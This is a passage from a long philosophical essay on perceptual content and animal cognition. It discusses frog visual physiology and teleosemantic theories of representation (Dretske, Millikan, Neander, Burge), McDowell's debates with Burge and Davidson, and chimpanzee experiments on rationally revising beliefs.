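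His most convincing example, in Balog's view, comes from the psychologist Béla Julesz. Julesz made pairs of images of many randomly placed dots. The two images looked identical, but he had shifted some of the dots slightly in one of them. When he showed one image to each eye, the shifted region seemed to float in front of or behind the rest. The visual system must have registered where the dots were, or there would have been no illusion, but it is hard to believe that it did so by working through a list of dots one by one.

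Fodor also used George Sperling's experiments on very brief visual memory. Sperling showed people rows of letters, for instance three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They could name only four or five letters. But if a tone just after the flash indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. They must have briefly retained information about most of the letters, though they didn't have time to name them all. *Perception and Iconic Memory* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's interpretation that the subjects were conscious of more letters than they could identify.

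Neither result shows that the information was pictorial. A store can hold a lot without being pictorial, and a computer can compare thousands of dots at once using only numbers. Psychologists call Sperling's store iconic memory, but *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?* treats the format of the stored information as an open question that needs its own argument. Balog adds that the picture principle is hard to apply to a brain. We know what a part of a painting is, but an arbitrary part of a brain event needn't represent anything, and Fodor doesn't say which parts count.

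Fodor thought that this nonconceptual content occurs only in early processing, before we are aware of anything. If so, a conceptualist can agree with him, because McDowell's claim concerns what a person experiences, at the personal level. McDowell can leave it to psychologists to find out what her visual system does at the subpersonal level. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, thinks this reply is too quick, because the letter experiments depended on what people came to believe about the letters, and presumably their experience justified those beliefs.

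### Two meanings of "nonconceptual"

Heck also separates two views that often go by the same name. On the *state view*, someone can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to say what it represents. On the *content view*, perception has a different kind of content from belief. The paint cards support only the state view. The woman's experience and a colour scientist's belief might have the same content, that the card is a certain exact shade, even though only the scientist needs a concept of that shade.

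Heck's best case for a different kind of content is the mental map each of us has of familiar places. A belief that the library is north of the station has parts that recur in other beliefs, which helps explain how we reason from it, but a map has no such parts. It also can't represent that the library is either north or south of the station without putting it in one place or the other, and no map is simply the negation of another. If you discover that the library is somewhere else, moving it on your map changes its relation to everything nearby, unlike replacing one sentence in a description.

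One might object that Heck has confused what a representation is like with what it represents. A sentence in blue ink needn't be about anything blue, and a picture in the brain might have the same content as a sentence. Toribio replies in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism* that the structure of a representation and the kind of content it can have are not independent in this way. The map supports this, since its structure stops it from representing "either north or south".

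Heck thinks that visual experience resembles a map and that, strictly speaking, anything that looks blue looks a completely specific shade of blue. This conflicts with Sellars, who held that a tie across a room can look red without looking any particular red. Heck's claim about shades is plausible for a paint card in good light, but much less so for something at the edge of one's vision. The argument from maps doesn't depend on that claim. Heck also holds that an experience can be a person's reason for a belief even if the two have different kinds of content. If that is right, McDowell's argument that experience must be conceptual to give us reasons fails.

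### What McDowell gave up

McDowell withdrew two of his assumptions in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008). He had thought that an experience must have propositional content, the kind that judgements have and that we express in whole sentences. He had also thought that this content must include everything the experience enables us to know without inference. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a cardinal and immediately knows what it is. On the revised view, the concept of a cardinal needn't be part of how the bird looks to her. The bird may look the same to a friend who has never heard of cardinals, and the two differ in what they can recognise it as.

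He still holds that the experience of both is conceptual. It presents the bird's shape, colour and position in a form they could use in judgements, even if they haven't yet picked out every aspect or found words for it. This helps with the paint cards, because the woman no longer needs a concept of each shade before she can see it. She can form one by attending to the card. But it also makes McDowell's position harder to distinguish from that of his opponents, who accept that we can form concepts for what we see. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) argues that he should have kept his original view.

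### From the paint shop to creatures without concepts

Even if the woman's experience has nonconceptual content, as the critics claim, a creature with no concepts at all might still be unable to see the cards. She lacks a concept for one shade, but she has the concepts of a colour, a card and a wall, and she might need these for anything to look to her like a coloured object. Peacocke himself at first denied that a creature without concepts could have states with nonconceptual content, but later changed his mind.

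Evans was more cautious than many who use his term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that information from the senses is nonconceptual and at first unconscious, and becomes conscious only when it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. On that view, an animal without such a system could have information about its surroundings but no conscious experience of them. So one can accept Evans's argument from fineness of grain and still think, as he did, that concepts greatly affect what a creature is aware of.

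If the critics are right that some of a person's perceptual states represent things without concepts, then we can't conclude that an animal's states represent nothing just because they involve no concepts. But the woman's experience can't show what such a state would be like in a creature that has never formed a judgement, because she has formed many. To say that an animal's state is about a fly, and is mistaken when there is no fly, we need to explain what makes it about flies without relying on what the animal could think or say.

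## A frog that snaps at flies

A frog hunts by sight and chooses its food only by size and movement. It mostly ignores anything that keeps still, so it will starve surrounded by dead flies, but it will leap at a scrap of meat dangled in front of it.

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, looked for the source of this selectiveness in the eye. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested the retina with small spots of light. Lettvin's group wanted to show frogs the kinds of things they might eat or flee from. They laid a leopard frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, which keeps a frog still, and put an electrode into its optic nerve or into the part of the brain where the nerve ends. They placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of its eye. They held objects against the inside of the hemisphere with small magnets and moved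 them with a larger magnet on the outside.

Almost all the nerve fibres fell into four groups. One group responds to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another to moving edges only, and another to dimming. The fourth group, which the researchers called convexity detectors, responds to a small dark object that moves into view, and keeps responding if the object stops there. These fibres ignore the straight edge of a large dark square but respond if a corner comes in first. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, a convexity detector did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. The researchers wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

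The experiment doesn't fully support that name. The frogs lay still throughout, so the recordings show what excites a fibre but not what makes a frog snap, and the objects weren't bugs. A fibre that responds to both a fly and a black disc on a magnet might be a fly detector that responds to the disc by mistake, or a detector of small, dark, moving things that responds correctly to both. Philosophers have argued about this ever since, usually by imagining a simpler frog, with a single brain state that occurs when something small, dark and moving passes its eyes and that causes it to snap. They ask what this state represents, if anything.

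### Flies, or flies and pellets

One obvious suggestion is that the state represents flies because it carries information about them. Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Leaving out some details about background conditions, a state R carries the information that C is the case only if

P(C | R) = 1

That is, given R, the probability of C must be 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains this with one of Dretske's examples. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them, a ringing doorbell would no longer carry that information.

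Suppose the frog's state occurs 100 times in a week, 90 times because of a fly and 10 times because a researcher flicked a black pellet past it. The probability of a fly, given the state, is 0.9, so the state doesn't carry the information that there is a fly. But the probability that there is a fly *or* a pellet is 1. If the state represents whatever it carries information about, it represents flies-or-pellets, and the frog was right all 100 times. If the frog snaps at a falling seed tomorrow, we have to add seeds to what the state represents.

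Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content. The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. If a friend's talk about his dog reminds you of the cat you had as a child, your thought is about the cat, not about cats-or-talk-of-dogs.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. If a woman sees a bin bag at dusk and thinks it is a crow, the bag can make her think of crows only because crows do. If crows stopped making her think of crows, such bags would stop too. But if she learned to recognise bags, crows would still make her think of crows. On Fodor's view, her thought is about crows because the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones and not the other way round.

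This doesn't make the frog's state about flies. If all flies turned white and stopped triggering it, black pellets would still trigger it. Flies and pellets both trigger the state only because small, dark, moving things do, so the state represents small, dark, moving things, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake about what is there. Fodor was happy to accept this. The woman's case is harder for him because he needs to explain why one connection depends on the other. The natural explanation is that she already has the concept of a crow and is trying to apply it correctly, but the theory was meant to explain how she could have such a concept.

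### What the frog's state is for

Teleosemantics tries to ground the missing standard of correctness in biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. In the same way, a state might have the function of indicating something even when it fails to do so.

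Dretske took this route in the 1980s and pointed out a difficulty with it himself. Some marine bacteria that thrive without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygenated water, where they die. Whether this is a mistake depends on the magnets' function. It is a mistake if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

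Dretske first suggested that a creature's state can be about something like oxygen, rather than the signals the creature uses to detect it, only if the creature can learn new ways to detect it. But that would mean no creature represents its surroundings through an inborn sense alone, and Dretske later dropped the requirement.

The frog presents the same difficulty. Natural selection favoured its detector both for responding to small, dark, moving things and for getting frogs fed, because the detector got frogs fed by responding to such things. Neither effect was a by-product, as the thumping of the heart is.

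The American philosopher Ruth Millikan proposes that we work out what the state represents by looking at whatever uses it. In the frog, this is the system that catches prey. That system helped past frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that the state represents food at that place. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore mistaken.

On Millikan's theory, a state can represent something that it seldom correctly detects. Suppose an ancestral frog snaps 100 times and catches only 20 insects, while its other targets are seeds, shadows and bits of leaf. Each snap uses one unit of energy and each insect provides ten, so the frog ends up 100 units better off than a frog that never snaps. It gains energy overall as long as more than one snap in ten succeeds. Natural selection would favour this frog because of the 20 insects, so the state that triggers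 the snaps represents food, although it is wrong four times out of five. By Dretske's original definition, the state doesn't carry the information that there is food, because the probability of food given the state is only 0.2.

Critics complain that Millikan's theory can put too much into the content. Past frogs didn't benefit from snapping at a fly that carried a disease, or at a healthy fly with a crow beside it, so critics ask whether the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Paul Pietroski made a related objection with imaginary animals called kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state caused by red things. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads.

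On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, since only that helped their ancestors survive. Yet a kimu would run to a red flag surrounded by snorf, and it might not recognise a snorf if it met one. Millikan accepts this result. It seems a serious drawback, because the kimu's run to the flag is baffling if they represent the absence of snorf, whereas seeing something red would explain it.

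Karen Neander avoids this by asking what the visual system has the function of *responding* to. A frog's eyes aren't sensitive to whether something is nutritious, so natural selection can't have favoured them for being sensitive to it. It favoured them for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, and for Neander that is what the frog's state represents. On the same theory, the kimu's state represents red. Her theory also explains why the frog's state is about an object and not the light it reflects, since the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't nutritious. The theory still allows for error, because a frog with damage to part of its brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

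The British philosopher Nicholas Shea has tried to combine information with function. In 2007 he argued that Millikan's theory should also require the state to carry information about what it represents. The state can meet this condition without guaranteeing that what it represents is present. Suppose food is within the frog's reach 2% of the time overall, but 20% of the time when the state occurs. Food is then ten times as likely as usual when the state occurs, and the prey-catching system can use that.

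In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea looks for the correlation that best explains how a system achieves what evolution or learning has shaped it to achieve. For the frog, a correlation with food at a certain place is a good candidate, because it explains how snapping there keeps the frog alive. But a defender of Neander can reply that the correlation with small, dark, moving things explains how the frog manages to snap at the right place at all.

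*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to settle what the frog's state represents, and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau think there may be nothing to settle in so simple an animal. That seems right for the frog, because frogs do nothing that would show which of these contents their state has. Still, the proposals all allow that the state can be mistaken, and they are all compatible with its being about something at a particular place.

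Another objection is that these theories make representation depend on history. Davidson imagined a freak collision of particles producing a replica of him. A frog might arise in the same way. It would snap at flies like any other frog, but since it has no ancestors, selection would have given its parts no functions, and on these theories its states would represent nothing. Many people find this absurd. Defenders reply that the nature of representation may surprise us, just as we discovered that a liquid that looks and tastes like water isn't water if it is made of something other than H₂O. That is a fair reply, but a biologist could explain each of the new frog's snaps in the same way as an ordinary frog's, which is awkward for these theories.

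### Burge's threshold

Tyler Burge thinks theories like these find representation in far too many places. If information and a biological function are enough, then the bacteria represent oxygen-free mud, and a plant that turns towards the window may represent the sun. Burge says the word "represent" adds nothing in such cases. We can explain what the plant does by saying that its growth varies with the light and that this helped its ancestors, without mentioning anything that could be true or false. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge holds that states that can be correct or incorrect belong to a distinct psychological kind, which we can't reduce to reliable causes, information or useful correlations.

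Burge also argues that biological success differs from accuracy. In the example above, the frog's state did its biological job well enough while being wrong 80 times out of 100. A frog with a more accurate but slower detector might have starved. Millikan can answer that she never equated the two, since her theory explains the frog's survival by the 20 times the state was correct. But this shows only that we can describe the state as correct on those occasions, and Burge's complaint was that we don't need to.

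Burge thinks genuine perception begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive something as having the same size, shape or colour while its effect on the senses changes. A fly 3 millimetres across at a distance of 18 centimetres takes up about one degree of a frog's view, and so does something 3 centimetres across at 1.8 metres. A system that registers only the angle can't tell them apart. An animal with size constancy can recognise the fly as the same size when it is further away and its image on the retina is smaller.

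This matters to Burge because the images that such an animal treats alike may differ in size. They all come from things of a certain size, so we have to mention the size of those things to explain what the animal does. The animal doesn't need to reason about any of this. According to Schwarz's summary of the book in *Review of Tyler Burge*, the animal needs neither language nor knowledge of what makes something an object of the relevant kind.

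In 2004, Stefan Schuster and colleagues reported an experiment on size constancy in archerfish, which shoot down insects with a jet of water. The fish have to look up through the water's surface, which bends light, so an insect's apparent size depends on the fish's position as well as the insect's distance. The researchers rewarded the fish for shooting at targets of one actual size and varied where the targets were. The fish learned to pick out the right size, even from positions that weren't used in training, so they hadn't just memorised which image went with which reward.

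It is less obvious whether the frog passes this test. Lettvin's group used degrees of visual angle to measure the objects that excite the convexity detectors, and nothing they report suggests that a single fibre takes distance into account. But Jörg-Peter Ewert and a colleague found in 1973 that common toads, which hunt in much the same way, choose prey by its actual size over short distances. If they are right, a toad may perceive the size of a beetle although no single fibre in its optic nerve registers it.

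Constancy is also a less clear threshold for perception than it appears. *Perceptual Constancy* gives the textbook definition of constancy, stability in perceptual response. The convexity detectors respond in nearly the same way when the light is 300 times dimmer. This is stability of a sort, so the optic nerve seems to perceive. Burge can reply that the fibre is only insensitive to brightness, while the archerfish has to combine the size of an image with its own position to get the size of the insect. But a phone camera combines several measurements to correct for yellow lamplight, and few people would say that it perceives a white shirt. Burge answers that perception belongs to a whole individual that uses it in acting, not to a component.

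### The frog's eye and the frog

McDowell insists on the same point in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994; reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002). He is replying to Dennett, who had distinguished the personal level from the subpersonal level. When a woman catches a ball, she sees where it is going. Her visual system compares the images from her two eyes, but she doesn't, and she may not know that there are two images. Seeing the ball is personal, and comparing the images is subpersonal. McDowell applies the distinction to frogs, but since frogs aren't persons, he speaks of "froggy" and "sub-froggy" dealings with content.

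Dennett had approved of a suggestion to change the title of the 1959 paper to "What the frog's eye tells the frog". McDowell thinks the original was better. Signals from the eye go to other parts of the animal, such as the part that controls its movements, so "the frog's eye talks to the frog's brain, not to the frog". If the frog learned about flies from messages sent by its own eye, it would need something like introspection, an idea he finds ludicrous. In his view, the frog's surroundings tell it things, not its eye. "Tell" is a metaphor here too, but he thinks the literal truth behind it is that the frog becomes informed that a bug-like object is in a certain place.

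McDowell thinks that when we describe one part of the brain as telling another something, we are only speaking as if what passes between them had content. He borrows Dennett's description of the brain as a syntactic engine, a mechanism that works on the physical structure of its inputs, regardless of what those inputs mean. A pocket calculator is also a syntactic engine, since it works without any knowledge of numbers. An animal is a semantic engine, because it deals with things in its environment. McDowell has no objection to scientists describing brains as if they processed information. If we opened a frog and found only a uniform jelly, we couldn't understand how it manages to live as it does. These descriptions explain what *enables* the frog to be in touch with flies, but not what its being in touch with them *consists in*, which for McDowell is its living competently in its environment.

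In the same year as *Mind and World*, McDowell credits an animal without any concepts with genuine content about what is in front of it. That leaves little of the claim that creatures without conceptual capacities have no states about objective things. He also has to decide what the frog becomes informed of. Its way of life suggests bugs, but the physiology of its eyes suggests small moving specks, so he settles for "bug-like object". This is close to Neander's answer, though he reaches it without a theory of functions. But he relies on the idea that a frog lives *competently*, and it is hard to say what makes a frog competent without saying what its abilities are for.

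The claim that subpersonal content is only "as if" has met more resistance, because much of cognitive science explains animal and human behaviour by what brains represent. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and other amphibians and rotated their eyes 180 degrees. After the nerves grew back, the frogs struck downwards at a lure held above them, and they never learned to correct this. Lettvin's group repeated the cutting without rotating the eyes, and found that the fibres had grown back to their old places in the brain, where they form a map of the retina.

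This explains the misdirected strikes. Activity at a given point on the map makes the frog strike at the place that used to project to that point. Now that the eye is upside down, a lure above the frog produces the activity that prey below used to produce. It is natural to say that the map represents the lure as below when it is above, and that this error explains the miss. The map can be in error only if it has content.

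McDowell could say that the *frog* is wrong about where the lure is, and that the map explains how the frog comes to be wrong. He also stresses that "as if" descriptions aren't arbitrary, because the physiology limits which ones we can give. But he calls them "as if" because the structures in the brain have no meaning *for* the brain, and his opponents can agree with that. They claim only that the map has the function of guiding strikes to the right place, and that it can therefore be wrong about the place. McDowell's argument shows that brains don't understand anything, which isn't enough to show that nothing in them represents anything.

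On either view, Sperry's frog can be wrong about the world, so we can fairly say that frogs represent where their prey is. It is much harder to justify saying that they understand anything about flies, because a frog that keeps striking at the ground every time it sees food overhead isn't revising anything in light of the evidence.

### What perceptual science can settle

The difference between an animal and its parts also matters in a long argument between Burge and McDowell about human perception. They disagree about McDowell's claim that a woman who sees a candle has a reason for her belief, and that a woman fooled by a mirror lacks this reason. McDowell's view is a form of disjunctivism, so named because it treats an appearance as *either* a fact revealed to the perceiver *or* something that merely seems to be one.

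In "Disjunctivism and Perceptual Psychology" (2005), Burge argued that disjunctivism conflicts with science. Psychologists explain what someone perceives by how her visual system transforms the light that reaches it. If two people's visual systems start in the same condition and receive the same light, they should enter the same kind of perceptual state. Burge took disjunctivists to deny that the two people share any state that helps explain what they perceive.

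McDowell replied in 2010 that this wasn't his view, and that a disjunctive account of perceptual experience can survive Burge's attack. In "Disjunctivism Again" (2011), Burge repeated his charge that McDowell makes perception too intellectual, but argued mainly that McDowell was wrong to set aside perceptual psychology as irrelevant. In "Tyler Burge on Disjunctivism (II)" (2013), McDowell again replied that his position is compatible with the science.

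Others have mostly discussed how much the science assumes. *Disjunctivism and Cartesian Idealization* sides with McDowell, arguing that scientists treat perceptual processing as if it had a sharp boundary to make it manageable to study, and that philosophers needn't draw the same boundary. Subotić (2023), in *Misfiring*, reports a further criticism by Charles Goldhaber, who argued that Burge's case fails when compared with the psychological literature and depends instead on Burge's assumptions about human rationality.

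McDowell seems to be right that the science can't refute him in the way Burge hoped. A perfect forgery and a real banknote may be alike in every respect a chemist can measure, yet only the banknote is money. Similarly, the two women may be in the same kind of visual state although only one is in a position to know there is a candle in front of her. That doesn't show that she has a better *reason*, since Burge could explain the difference by saying that her belief is true and the other woman's isn't.

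But McDowell can't deny that findings about visual systems bear on what an animal or a person perceives, because he himself used the physiology of the frog's eye to conclude that frogs see moving specks and not bugs. He can only say that such findings don't settle what a person has reason to believe, and a frog has no reasons of that kind.

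## Chimpanzees that change their choice when the evidence changes

The frogs whose eyes Roger Sperry rotated never learned to strike in the right direction. Chimpanzees are much better at correcting themselves. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees do this by weighing evidence. The researchers ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda.

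In the first experiment, the researchers hid a piece of apple in one of two boxes. An experimenter gave the chimpanzee a clue pointing to one box and let her choose, then gave her a clue pointing to the other box and let her choose again. The strong clue was a view of the apple through a window in the box, and the weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. The order of the strong and weak clues varied.

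The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the weak clue came first. The order of the clues would make no difference to a chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue, because she would switch every time, or to one that always stuck to her first choice, because she would never switch. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a talk on these studies, gives results for two such experiments with 15 chimpanzees. If order didn't matter, a difference as large as the one in either experiment would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand times. The chimpanzees still made plenty of mistakes. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025), they made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one.

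Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* reports that the chimpanzees gave the most weight to seeing food, then to hearing it, then to seeing traces of it such as crumbs. So a rattle from one box is weaker evidence than food seen through a window in the other, but stronger than crumbs beside it.

These results don't show why the chimpanzees switched. Jan Engelmann, the senior author, said in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that one can revise a belief without really thinking about the evidence. For example, a chimpanzee might just go for an apple she can see and forget about the rattle. The third experiment tested this by adding a box with no clue and then removing the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the rattling box over the one with no clue, so they hadn't forgotten the rattle.

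The chimpanzees might also have preferred whichever box made more noise. In the fourth experiment, the experimenter either shook a box a second time or let the chimpanzee hear another piece of food drop into it. The chimpanzees switched to that box more often after hearing the extra piece than after the second shake. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees can tell new evidence from a repetition. But a second piece of food would also make the box a bigger prize, so this experiment is less convincing than the others.

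### A stone that could have made the noise

Suppose you believe there are tomatoes in the pantry, and then you look and find none. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, call this evidence an overriding defeater because it supports the opposite belief. You can respond to it without thinking about evidence. An undermining defeater removes your reason for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. If a traffic warden tells you that the stranger who gave you directions to the post office is a pathological liar, you no longer have a reason to follow those directions, but you have learned nothing about where the post office is.

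The fifth experiment tested whether chimpanzees respond to undermining defeaters. A chimpanzee heard a box rattle and chose it, and the experimenter then showed her that it contained either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In another version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen that either had a picture of an apple glued to it or was transparent. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen. It made no detectable difference whether the original clue was a sight or a sound.

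The leaf is a control because it is as new and inedible as the stone. A chimpanzee who was merely distracted or disappointed should have reacted to both the same way. To react differently, she had to connect the stone with a noise she had heard earlier. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who wasn't involved in the study, told Live Science that this is a kind of rationality the first two experiments don't show.

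The standard rule for updating probabilities makes the effect of the stone clearer. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be in either box, and that a shaken box rattles 90% of the time if the apple is in it and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a rattle, the probability that the apple is in that box is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A box with a stone in it rattles whether or not the apple is there. The probabilities of a rattle with and without the apple, 0.9 and 0.1, therefore both become 1, and the probability that the apple is in the box drops back to 0.5. If the box contains a leaf instead of a stone, that probability stays at 0.9, because a leaf wouldn't make the box rattle.

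At 0.5, though, a chimpanzee has no more reason to switch than to stay, unless she has some other clue. Switching becomes the better choice if she also takes the stone as a sign that the thing in the box was a stone all along. In that case the stone is partly an overriding defeater, like the empty pantry. The picture of the apple raises the same doubt.

It is also easy to write a program that does this sum, and the program could switch boxes for the same reason as the chimpanzees without being aware of anything. Hanna Schleihauf, who led the study, told ScienceAlert that the chimpanzees' changes of mind were evidence that they are aware of why they hold their beliefs. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of which evidence supports which belief, but much weaker evidence that they think *about* that support.

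### Finding food by learning where it isn't

In an ancient story usually credited to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog follows a scent to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, smells nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog may have reasoned that the animal it was tracking took one of the three paths and didn't take either of the first two, so it took the third.

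Josep Call, who also worked on the Ngamba study, published a test of this kind of reasoning in 2004. He gave 30 great apes a choice between two cups, one of which held food. When he shook the empty cup and it made no sound, the apes as a group picked the other one, although they had neither seen nor heard the food. Further tests indicated that they weren't simply avoiding silent cups or learning during the study to use sound as a signal.

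But an ape could pass this test without thinking that the food is in one cup *or* the other. She might think there may be food in the left cup and, separately, that there may be food in the right cup. When the left cup turns out to be empty, she tries the right one because it is the only cup remaining.

In 2016 Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published a test for children that separates these possibilities. An experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows the child that A is empty. A child who only rules out A will choose among the other three cups and pick B a third of the time. A child who remembers that a sticker was in A or B will know that B has a sticker, while C and D each have a 50% chance. Three-year-olds did better than chance, but children of two and a half didn't. Other researchers have since reported that a grey parrot called Griffin and some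 baboons passed versions of this test.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla has suggested that Chrysippus's dog might have a mental map with a probability attached to each place. A map like this would also explain the cup results. When the animal learns that A is empty, the probability for B rises from one half to one while those for C and D stay the same, and the animal needs nothing that corresponds to the words "or" and "not". So the exclusion experiments show that some animals can use one fact to find out another, but not that they think in anything like sentences. Still, it is hard to describe what these animals do without saying that they expect the food to be in a particular place.

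### Davidson's argument that animals have no beliefs

Donald Davidson would not have called this expectation a belief. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he borrows a story from Norman Malcolm about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak, and most of us would say that it thinks the cat is up there. The oak might also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time, and Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat is up the tree under either of those descriptions. He argues that having a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, and that nothing the dog does shows that it has them.

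This is a reason to be careful in saying what an animal believes, but it doesn't show that the animal believes nothing. The chimpanzees on Ngamba also give more evidence of belief than a dog barking at a tree. They treat an apple differently from a picture of one, and they respond differently to a rattle when a stone could have caused it. That is at least the beginning of a set of connected beliefs.

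In his main argument, Davidson claims that a creature can't have beliefs without the concept of belief, and can't have that concept without language. If both claims are true, no animal without language has beliefs.

He supports the first premise with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He thinks this can surprise him only if he notices a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, which requires a belief about a belief. He grants that a person can believe something without ever being surprised about it, but thinks no creature could have a stock of beliefs without being open to this kind of surprise.

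The tomato example is a problem for this premise. You expected tomatoes, found none, and now believe there are none. All of these thoughts are about tomatoes. You *could* go on to think that you had been wrong, but your belief would already have changed. Davidson could reserve the word "surprise" for people who have that further thought, but then he would need another reason to say that a creature without that thought has no beliefs.

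Davidson admits that his second premise is weak. Having the concept of belief means understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. He thinks we get this idea from talking with other people about a world we share, but he doesn't know how to prove that there is no other way to get it. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and others reported that great apes watching a film looked towards the place where an actor wrongly thought something was hidden. The apes may only have learned that people search where they last saw a thing. Even so, the experiment shows that settling the second premise takes evidence, and Davidson offered very little.

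### What McDowell allows animals

McDowell agrees with Davidson that language makes a great difference, but he doesn't accept this conclusion about animals. In his lecture on Sellars, he complains that philosophers who share his view of language often treat talk of animal awareness as a courtesy. His extreme case is Descartes, who thought animals were automata. McDowell says we can be serious when we credit animals with purposes, awareness and even knowledge, and that our own way of having reasons has "intelligible precursors" in their lives.

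He still denies that the chimpanzees respond to reasons as such. But he regards reserving the word "conceptual" for language users as a choice of terminology, so he does not disagree about the facts with someone who says that the chimpanzees have a concept of food.

In *Mind and World*, McDowell distinguishes having an environment from having a world. Biological needs shape an animal's life, and its environment presents it with a series of problems and opportunities. A rational being has a free and distanced relation to what is around her, which McDowell calls having a world. A chimpanzee looks at a box in case there is an apple in it. A visitor to the sanctuary might look at the same box and wonder who built it, or whether apples grow in Uganda, even though neither answer would help her get food.

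The experiments are consistent with this description, since the chimpanzees were looking for food throughout. But McDowell also claims that non-rational animals do something like responding to basic practical reasons and nothing like responding to *theoretical* reasons, which are reasons for believing something. That claim now looks doubtful. A rattle is a reason to believe that the apple is in the box, and the stone takes that reason away. McDowell could reply that for the chimpanzee the rattle is only a reason to *reach* for the box. That reply works well enough for the first experiment but less well for the fifth, because the stone only matters to where she should reach if it changes what the noise is evidence of.

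### What stepping back would look like

A chimpanzee who gives up a box because of a stone may simply have lost the inclination to choose it that the rattle gave her. Or she may have considered whether the rattle was a good reason to choose it. Engelmann described her thoughts in the second way in 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, then asked how anyone could think such a thing without words. Krupenye, who wasn't involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the chimpanzees seem to reflect in some way, but he is agnostic about what their reflection contains.

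It would help to know whether chimpanzees ever *look* for a defeater. If a chimpanzee who had been fooled by a stone started tipping up rattling boxes before she chose, but not boxes she could see into, she would be acting as if she wondered whether food was making the rattle.

*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports behaviour that comes close to this. When apes received new evidence that conflicted with the old and was equally strong, they double-checked before following it, and looked first where they had originally expected the food. This would be odd if they were thinking only about the latest evidence, as Brian Leahy and Susan Carey's work suggests apes may have done in earlier studies. Unease at the conflicting clues could explain why an ape looks around, but not why she starts with her own earlier choice.

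*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a newer experiment that adds a competitor, who chooses the opposite box. The 22 chimpanzees could see whether the competitor's choice was based on evidence, even when they couldn't see the evidence itself. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round. This might show that they treat another's choice as evidence, which would be a problem for Davidson. But the chimpanzees' own evidence also differed between the two conditions, so a chimpanzee who ignored the competitor completely might still be quicker to abandon a guess than a choice based on something she had seen.

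McDowell's claim that stepping back requires language could turn out to be false. If an ape hesitated, went to look for the stone and then chose, it would be hard to name anything she had failed to do except talk. Insisting that she hadn't stepped back would make his claim true by definition.

But McDowell's idea involves more than checking evidence. The pedestrian in front of the van can ask whether she should run at all. The chimpanzees reconsider where the apple is, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they can reconsider whether to go after it. So they revise their choices in response to evidence, and to some extent they may treat evidence *as* evidence, but they don't show the freedom over their own inclinations that McDowell has in mind. They also seem to understand something about the boxes, namely that a stone could have made the noise.

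### Whether reason changes how we see

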